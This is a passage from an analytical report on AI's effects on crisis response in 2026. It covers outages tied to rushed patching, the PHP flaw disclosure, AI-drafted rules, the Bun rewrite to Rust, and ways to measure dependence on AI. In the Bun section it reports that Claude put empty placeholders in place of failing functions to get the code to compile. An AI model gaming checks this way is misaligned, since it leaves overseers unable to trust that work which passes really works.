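| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines systems | No technical cause |
| 17 November | Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Routine maintenance" |

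Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also had an outage that week. Reports put Microsoft's outage at 24 to 36 hours. The FAA stopped take-offs across the country for about four hours. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted about 9,200 cancelled flights that Friday, although Hindustan Times reports more than 2,000.

Many people suspected that a cyberattack had caused the outages, but officials denied it and described separate failures that followed maintenance or technical changes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile involvement, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. Jonathan Gould, the head of the main US bank regulator, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident" (Vicens and Anand, 2026).

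Officials did connect some of the disruption to patching. Rubio said that companies' efforts to patch their systems were at times causing short-term disruption, but he did not tie this to a particular outage. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that badly installed patches had played a part in the NSA and banking outages. By 24 November, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) attributed that explanation to US officials in general.

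The most detailed account came from three unnamed people, who told *The Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately informed members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc repeated this but warned that her own outlet had not verified it. An unnamed person at a major bank told Vicens and Anand that the bank was hurrying to deal with a large number of patches, but did not say that any of them had caused an outage.

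These accounts can all be true. The outages could be unrelated in the sense that no attacker or shared fault caused them, and several organisations could still have been under the same pressure to patch quickly. The NSA's "routine maintenance" could easily include installing a security patch.

But none of the biggest failures involved a hurried fix for a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft blamed a bug that had been in its software for months, along with a shortage of server capacity. The FAA's trouble began when a contractor installed a router, and Workday's began during a safety exercise. Microsoft's 1,200 fixes measure the work it was creating for customers, so they aren't evidence about its own outage.

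JPMorgan's failure is only partly explained. The bank reported a software bug, while Hindustan Times reported a hardware bug, and neither account shows whether a security patch introduced the bug. The outages at United and Apple are even harder to assess because the press reported no technical cause for them. FOX 5 Atlanta noted that the authorities and companies had not yet released full technical details of how so many upgrades and bugs caused problems within days of each other.

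Several security specialists nevertheless describe how this kind of failure could happen. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, told The Business Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because there are so many and attackers can exploit flaws that are already public.

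In the 20-day repair, skipping the four days of testing cuts such a team's time from 9.2 days to 5.2 and raises its speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8. The speed-up calculated with Amdahl's law doesn't account for customers who can't reach their money because the patch broke something.

### Whether undiscovered flaws would have cost more

Steinhauer does not think the outages are a reason to stop looking for flaws. He compares the work to repairing a cracked bridge, where closing the road is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. He hopes discoveries will peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems.

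The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that security patches caused the outages at banks and the NSA, but similarly argues that without AI the flaws would have remained and could have led to something worse. Its main example is PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use.

In 2024 a PHP developer raised concerns about how the language behaved when it ran out of memory. According to Mint's *Explained* (2026), nobody found a way to exploit the problem at the time, and it was difficult to fix without breaking existing websites. In August 2026 Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security firm Calif, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same flaws a few weeks later using its own AI tool and models from Google and OpenAI.

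Fixing the flaws took much longer than confirming they existed. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent two months leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers. The coalition planned to release the patch on 21 October, but details leaked the day before.

Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes a report from Amazon that one of its decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. By that night it had seen millions. Nobody has established whether the attackers were using AI.

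The patch therefore came too late for any site that attackers reached early, even though AI had found the flaws two months before. A faster search would hardly have helped. Two stopgaps gave defenders more time. In the hours before the announcement, Cloudflare developed ways to block the attacks, and many organisations switched their websites off. Government sites in Finland, the Netherlands, Germany and France went offline, as did many Dutch hospital sites and the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Switching off a website needs no AI, but it deprives the public of the service. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reported that some sites might stay vulnerable for days or even months despite the patch.

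Wiz's later discovery of the same flaws is good evidence for Cato's view. Two friendly teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, so a hostile team with similar models could probably have found them too, and it would not have spent two months preparing a patch. Leaving PHP alone was therefore no longer safe by August 2026.

The software was probably safer in 2024, when a developer came close to finding the flaw and nobody could turn it into an attack. AI made the flaw urgent to fix and also helped to fix it. Defenders therefore have a strong reason to use AI once attackers have it, but this doesn't show that websites are safer than they were before either side had it.

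The search may also have helped the attackers directly. Amazon could not tell how the attackers who targeted its decoy on 17 October had learned about the flaws. If the information leaked from the people preparing the patch, the defenders' discovery gave the attackers their early start. The attackers may instead have found the flaws themselves, in which case the defenders discovered them just in time.

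The PHP case also doesn't justify every hurried patch at a bank. Whether a hurried patch was justified depends on which flaw the bank was fixing and whether attackers would have used it before the bank finished testing. VulnCheck knew of attacks on about one in 70 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Unlike the PHP patch, fixes for many of the others could probably have waited another four days for a proper test.

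## AI help with drafting public responses and rebuilding capacity

How much AI speeds up public responses and the rebuilding of lost capacity depends on which stages take the time. A government that wants a new safety rule has to consult the public, draft the rule and get it through a legislature or a legal review, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it without asking anyone. Rebuilding something a society has lost, such as a computer system or a skilled workforce, also takes several stages.

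### Reading consultation replies

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read every response and record which themes it contains. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built a tool called Consult that uses AI for both steps, and people check each one.

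In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report Consult's first trial on a live consultation. They work for the incubator, so they were assessing their own team's product. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* describes the consultation, which ran for eight weeks, until 14 February 2025, and drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Four Scottish officials edited and approved Consult's list of themes. Six reviewers then divided up the answers and checked the themes Consult had assigned to each.

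The reviewers changed nothing in 60 per cent of the answers. The average F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.76. It combines P, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, with R, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult disagreed with people only slightly more than they disagreed with each other. The comparison may overstate how well Consult agrees with people, because the Scottish reviewers saw its answers before giving their own.

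Makinson and colleagues care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, since policymakers mostly want to know what people raised most often. They conclude that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the order, which understates the effect a little. On the question they use as an illustration, Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, but the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times, putting B first. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

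Consult was worst at identifying points that the list of themes didn't cover. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label for people who had given no reason. Reviewers made some of these changes by mistake, and they later decided that an earlier, longer list from Consult had covered most of the missing points. Even so, a minister who saw only Consult's summary would not have known that any points were missing.

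The reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per answer, or about six and a half hours per thousand typical answers. They said Consult had saved them a lot of time, but nobody timed the same work without it. They also found approving the list of themes slow and tiring, and it got no easier with practice.

The government projects a saving of 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million in staff costs, according to Computer Weekly. Spread over 600 consultations, that is 125 days each, or two and a half weeks' work for a team of ten.

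The reviewers wanted to check only some of the answers but did not yet trust Consult enough to do so. Checking fewer would save more time but make a missing theme harder to notice.

The Scottish Government found that people wanted the sector to be safer but disagreed about how to achieve it. Sorting the replies did not settle those disagreements, and the government still had to pass legislation.

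### Drafting rules

The US Department of Transportation planned to go further and have AI write the rules themselves. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that, according to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes of that to produce a first draft.

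This was a plan, and nobody had published a trial of it. The main public evidence of how well it might work is a demonstration in December. The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and had Gemini produce a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law.

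Staff objected that mistakes in these rules could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that the government had been losing its experts. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The department would need these people to check Gemini's drafts, and to write the rules if Gemini were unavailable.

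Even by Zerzan's own figures, the 20 minutes are a tiny part of the 30 days, which end before the White House review begins. After the review, the department normally has to publish the proposal, take public comments, respond to them and issue a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

A faster draft does little to shorten these later stages. A consultation stays open for weeks so that the people affected can find out about it and reply. Legislators take time to vote because they disagree about what the law should do, and better wording rarely changes that. Court cases also wait in queues. Suppose a new law takes four weeks to draft, eight to consult on, six to analyse the replies and 34 for hearings, votes and appeals, for a total of 52 weeks. If AI cuts drafting and analysis from ten weeks to one, the process still takes 43 weeks, which is only about 1.2 times as fast.

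A careless draft could even make the process longer. US law requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decisions, and a court that finds the reasoning inadequate can make the agency start again. If many departments produced drafts in minutes, the officials who review them could also face a backlog like that of the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports.

AI drafting could help much more in an emergency, when a government may be able to skip most of these stages. If a ministry needs two days to write an emergency order and one day to approve it, cutting the writing to two hours reduces the total from three days to just over one. But an emergency order gets the least scrutiny, so a mistake or omission in the draft is more likely to take effect.

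### Rebuilding software

Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and kept having to fix memory errors, many of which another language, Rust, prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines by hand, and says his team would never have done it. With an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, one engineer supervised the whole translation in 11 days. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

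He first spent about three hours with the model working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. On 4 May, the first day of writing, the copies added nearly 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into turning this code into a program that would run and pass Bun's tests.

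Those tests already existed. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run the same tests on the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers this crucial to automating so much of the work. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds two requirements: an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the rewrite will work. At Anthropic's list prices, the translation cost about $165,000.

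The engineer's knowledge mattered because the models took shortcuts. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, it put empty placeholders in place of some of the functions that caused errors. He noticed and changed the instructions.

The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known errors that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, a line that checked a result also carried out a step the program needed. Rust removes this kind of check from the finished version, so the step ran only in the version developers use for debugging.

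The 11 days ended on 14 May, when Sumner merged the translation into Bun's main code. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, started using it on 17 June. On 19 July, Willison noted that the translation had not yet appeared in a stable public release. It later did, in Bun 1.4. Doing a year of work in 11 days is a speed-up of about 33 times, but the translation then took at least nine more weeks to reach a stable release. If a translation by hand would have needed the same extra time, the overall speed-up is less than six times.

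Some customers adopted the Rust version while it was still a preview. Prisma, which runs other companies' software on its servers, did so because the preview passed Prisma's own tests, which the old version had failed. Prisma could judge this translation by its test results without deciding whether AI translations are trustworthy in general.

### Why old public systems are harder

Governments have plenty of software that needs the same treatment. In *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight use outdated programming languages. The two at the Treasury run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. Only three of the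 11 systems had complete replacement plans.

Systems this old may lack tests like Bun's. Many date from a time when automated testing was rare, and any tests they have may work only with the old code. CGI, an IT consultancy, reports that the original documentation is often incomplete, outdated or missing, and that agencies have a poor understanding of how their systems depend on one another. For an unusual benefit claim, the best record of what the government should pay may be the amount the old program pays.

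Engineers can turn that into a test by giving the old and new programs the same claims and comparing the results. This takes time and copies the old program's mistakes, but it doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote the new one. Because the old program has to be running, a government could use this method to replace a working system, but not to rebuild one that an attack had destroyed, unless it had saved a large set of past claims and results somewhere safe.

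Writing code may not be the slow part anyway. GAO describes four attempts by the Department of Veterans Affairs to modernise its health records since 2001. The department abandoned the first three, and for the fourth, begun in 2017, it bought a commercial system instead of writing its own. It started using the system in October 2020 and had installed it at five medical centres by April 2023, when it paused the rollout because veterans and clinicians said the system did not meet their expectations. AI might have fixed some of the problems they reported faster, but the department would still have needed people to use the system and report what was wrong.

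### Teaching laboratory skills

A society may also need to rebuild practical skills, for instance by training beginners to replace laboratory staff it has lost. One randomised trial provides some evidence on how much AI helps beginners, although the researchers were mainly concerned about misuse.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The participants worked on five laboratory tasks without a teacher, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

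Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed a core sequence of three tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

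There were signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

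These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only from the 28th day, and Hong and colleagues warn that newer models, better tools and more experienced users could all change the outcome. The trial also does not show that the models of 2025 were harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A recovery plan that relies on AI to train new laboratory staff would need a new trial with current models, preferably with human teachers, since a real training programme would probably have them.

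### Whether people would accept the response

Many public responses, such as evacuations and vaccination campaigns, work only if people cooperate. Cloudflare, by contrast, could block attacks on websites without asking the public.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) describes seven "Societal Warfare" games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, including former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI, particularly over lost jobs and safety, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

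The players concluded that the campaign's messages succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. They also struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks had become hard to tell apart. These were two-hour role-playing exercises, so they show what informed people think could happen but don't measure how the public would behave.

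RAND did not test whether a distrustful public would accept a response drafted by AI. Many people in the scenario would probably reject one, at least if they heard about the AI's role before they heard the advice. Hiding that role would be risky, since a leak would confirm what the campaign had been telling people. RAND also recommends that the government form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. These could speed up the response, but they would tie it to the companies the public distrusts.

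Distrust might matter less if someone the public already knows, such as a local doctor or fire chief, had checked the advice and could explain the reasons for it, though this would slow the government's response. A government could test in advance how much AI drafting affects people's willingness to comply by showing two groups the same emergency instructions, telling only one group that AI wrote the draft, and asking both whether they would follow them.

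## How to measure dependence on AI help

People who use AI to respond faster may lose skill at doing the work by hand, take on more work than they could do without it, and come to rely on several tools that all depend on one supplier. An organisation can measure each of these, and it can also switch the AI off and see what happens. It needs more than one measurement because the results can disagree. For example, a shopkeeper with forty branches would pass any arithmetic test but could not finish adding up the day's takings by hand before morning.

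### Skill

To measure skill, an organisation gives people who normally work with AI some real tasks without it, and records their times and mistakes. It compares the results with records from before it adopted AI, or with those of similar people who never used AI. It should pick the participants at random, because volunteers are likely to be the confident ones.

A test of dependence also has to make sure that people who are meant to work without AI actually do. In the first pilot of a trial with programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent. Shen and Tamkin eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

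People's performance with AI is a poor guide to how well they will work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Their scores with AI were consistently higher than their later scores without it. In the final round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, so the ones who did may have been weaker to begin with.

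The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of Polish endoscopists whose clinics had started using AI for some patients to mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations done without AI, and the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the clinics introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

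A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused a loss of skills. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced ones, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software,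 then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group, but their confidence intervals allow for a fall of more than 20 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp.

The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had the software, a habit that could disappear once they stop using it. If that is right, the Norwegian result is the better guide to a planned withdrawal, and the Polish result is the better guide to the first days of a sudden one.

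Less comforting explanations are also possible. The software didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. An organisation that tests its staff should therefore test them again after a week or two of unaided work, to see whether they were merely rusty.

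These endoscopists had learned to find polyps without AI. Students and new recruits may never learn to work without it, so researchers compare them with people who did. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews randomised trials that make this comparison, including those by Bastani, Barcaui, Kumar, and Contractor and Reyes.

| Trial | Participants | AI help | Later result without AI |
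|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | About 1,000 school students, in mathematics (all groups) | Ordinary GPT-4 tutor | Exam scores 17 per cent lower |
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Same trial | GPT-4 tutor that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
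| Kumar and colleagues (2026) | 968 people practising empathic communication | AI that assessed and guided their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

Because the trials assigned participants at random, they are good evidence that the AI caused these differences, at least in those settings. AI help can clearly improve learning as well as harm it. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would lift an average participant above about 61 per cent of the people who learned without AI.

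The outcome seems to depend on who does the thinking. The students with the ordinary tutor scored 48 per cent higher than the control group while practising, but did worse in the exam. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. Fan warns that this explanation is not yet established, because nobody randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

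Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group then averaged 50 per cent on a quiz without AI, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. The AI group didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who mostly had the AI write or repair their code averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 per cent or more. But these groups had only two to seven members each, and the members chose how to use the AI.

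People sometimes work faster with AI help but learn less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT finished one task in 5.9 minutes on average, while students without it took 11.4. Immediately afterwards, 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group could recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 per cent of the others. Recall is only an indirect measure of the ability to repair a program, but someone who can't recall any of their code will probably need longer to repair it in an emergency.

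Most of these trials lasted minutes or weeks, but the dependence that matters in a crisis may build up over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice showed more signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except those linked to elite competitions. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that people who were already improving slowly turned to AI.

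AI may also help newcomers catch up at work. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which those with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The study's researchers took this as a sign of faster learning. But the newer agents still had the assistant, so the comparison alone can't show whether they had learned faster or were relying on its help. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi recommend occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks without AI to find out.

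### Load

A skilled team can still fail if it has too much to do. To measure load, an organisation counts the tasks it handles in a busy week, leaves out those that can wait, and multiplies the rest by the time each takes by hand. It then compares the total with the hours its staff could work.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The firm can manage without the assistant as long as it keeps a contact centre able to take over, but it will be tempted to shrink the centre. Suppose the centre once employed 100 people who each answered 50 questions a day, and now 30 people and the AI together answer 8,000. If the AI stopped, the 30 could answer only 1,500, less than a fifth, and the backlog would grow by 6,500 questions a day.

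Breast screening offers real figures for such a calculation. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two people read every scan, or screening with AI support. AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A clinic that cut its reading staff by the same 44 per cent and then lost the AI would have about 1.8 times as much reading as its remaining staff could do. As a tolerable fallback, the remaining 56 per cent of staff could read every scan once instead of twice, so patients would still be screened but without a second opinion.

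Software companies may depend on AI much more. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People therefore wrote less than 20 per cent, and would have to write more than five times as much to produce the same amount without AI.

How much code Anthropic's engineers could write without Claude depends on how they spend their time now. If they spend a quarter of it writing their 20 per cent of the code and the rest directing and checking Claude, they could write four times as much without it, or 80 per cent of the present volume. If they already spend four-fifths of their time writing, they could reach only 25 per cent. The company's figure fits both cases, so it shows how heavily Anthropic uses Claude but not how dependent Anthropic is on it.

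The volume of code written with AI also overstates how much a company would have to replace if it lost access to AI. It wouldn't have to replace code that wasn't worth writing by hand. The studies of software output found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. In an emergency, a company might need only urgent repairs, which could be 5 per cent of its usual work or 50 per cent.

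The main weakness of a load calculation is that it assumes the people on the rota can do the job. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has deteriorated or the organisation has shut it down. Staff have to be available, competent, and practised enough to stay competent, so the calculation needs data from a recent skill test on how long they take to do the work without AI.

### Concentration

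An organisation can use many AI tools and still depend on one company. To measure this concentration, it can list every service that uses AI, including AI inside products it buys, and trace each one to the company that developed the model. It can then calculate what share of its essential AI work each developer supports. Shelby points out that these lists are often incomplete because delivery teams and vendors add AI without recording it.

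Counting names isn't enough when one supplier does most of the work. Economists often use a weighted count instead:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one supplier's share of the work. With three equal suppliers, N is 3. If one supports 80 per cent of the work and two others support 10 per cent each, N is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, so the organisation is not much better protected than if it had only one supplier.

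The evidence on how concentrated AI supply is consists largely of official warnings. Shelby cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. In 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few outside providers of models and infrastructure as a possible risk to the whole financial system. Shelby repeats these warnings but doesn't count the suppliers. A regulator could do so by asking every bank to list its AI suppliers. The combined lists would also show how many banks would lose AI help at the same time if a supplier failed, which no single bank can see from its own list.

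A low N is a clear warning, but a high N doesn't show how quickly staff could move to another supplier or whether that supplier would accept the work. It also doesn't rule out a shared failure, since models from different developers can have the same fault.

### Withdrawal

The most direct test is to switch the AI off on a quiet day, give the team a realistic problem and measure the fallback time. The result reflects any loss of skill, the workload and the time spent finding another tool. The test should last several days if possible, since a backlog takes time to build, and someone needs the authority to end it in a real emergency. An organisation that already records response times can learn the same things from an unplanned outage.

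*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people that tested how individuals perform after AI help is suddenly withdrawn. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had never had it.

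Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but AI helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it.

They fixed this in a second trial by testing everybody before the AI became available. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the group without AI 77 per cent. It was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. As in the other trials, people chose how to use the AI.

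A gap of six points after about a quarter of an hour is notable, but it is hard to apply to a crisis. Participants knew that mistakes carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on right answers, so some may have stopped trying once the work became harder. Hospital staff would try harder, but they might have relied on AI for years rather than minutes, and these trials can't show how the effect grows with time.

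Several larger withdrawals happened in 2026. Users lost Claude Fable 5 when it was suspended, and the US defence department ordered a stop to its own use of Claude. In August OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX had bought Cursor, a coding tool. In September OpenAI announced a pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

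We have no established figure for how much any of these cases slowed down the people affected. Even a good figure would measure something narrower than dependence on AI, because each case took away one model or one company's models and left others available. A programmer who moves from Claude to a competitor loses some time and some familiar habits but still works with AI. These cases could show how hard it is to change suppliers, but not how a team would manage without any models.

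Cursor would have been the easiest case to study, since its customers had about eleven weeks' notice. A company could have timed a set of typical repairs in September, timed them again with other models after the cut-off, and had a separate group do them by hand. The difference in time between the repairs done with other models and those done by hand would show how much the company depends on AI in general.

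### How dependence feeds itself

A measurement taken today can be out of date in a year, because dependence tends to grow even when the AI doesn't improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice, but has to step in at the moments that call for unusual skill. Practice becomes rarer as the machine becomes more reliable, so the best automated systems may need the most spending on training.

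Bainbridge also saw that the loss of skill is hidden at first, because the first generation of operators learned the job by hand and can rely on that knowledge for years, while their successors can't. Many of the people who supervise code written by AI today learned to program without it, so skill tests of current staff may give reassuring results until those people retire.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the process feeds itself. Suppose a team hands over 50 per cent of its tasks because the AI does them faster. With less practice the staff slow down, so the AI becomes the faster choice for some of the remaining tasks. If every 10 points of delegation leads to another 4, then

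d′ = 0.5 + 0.4d

where d is the share delegated this year and d′ is next year's share. Delegation goes from 50 per cent to 70, then 78, then 81, and settles at about 83, although the AI is no better than it was at the start. If every 10 points led to another 5, the team would end up delegating everything. Regular unaided practice would lower that second number, and so would an AI that teaches while it helps.

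Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present an economic model of a similar loss across a whole society. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. Accurate AI recommendations make that effort less worthwhile. If people cut back enough, shared knowledge can collapse even though each person still gets good advice. This collapse is a theoretical possibility rather than a forecast, and it depends on how readily people stop learning when they have good advice.

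Employers may reinforce the process through hiring. Fan points to economic models in which AI takes over the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from, and to early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. Each firm saves money and can still hire experienced people trained elsewhere, until too few firms train juniors.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to institutions. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI-run businesses, and uses AI for administration and policing, needs its citizens' work and cooperation less, so strikes and other refusals to cooperate put less pressure on it. Competition pushes companies and states to keep replacing people with AI. People may therefore understand what is happening but lack the power to reverse it.

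Inferring a whole society's loss of control from one firm's savings is a large step, so far supported by argument rather than measurement. But the argument points to a form of dependence that tests of skill and load would miss. Staff may be fully able to do the work by hand even though nobody with the authority to switch off the AI can afford to do so.

### The comparison with older technologies

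People who worry less about dependence on AI can point out that societies already depend on many machines. Few city dwellers could feed themselves without lorries and refrigeration, and hardly anyone thinks they should practise doing so. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist accepts that society has mostly benefited from machines that took over small skills, but says earlier machines could not take over people's attention, creativity and reason.

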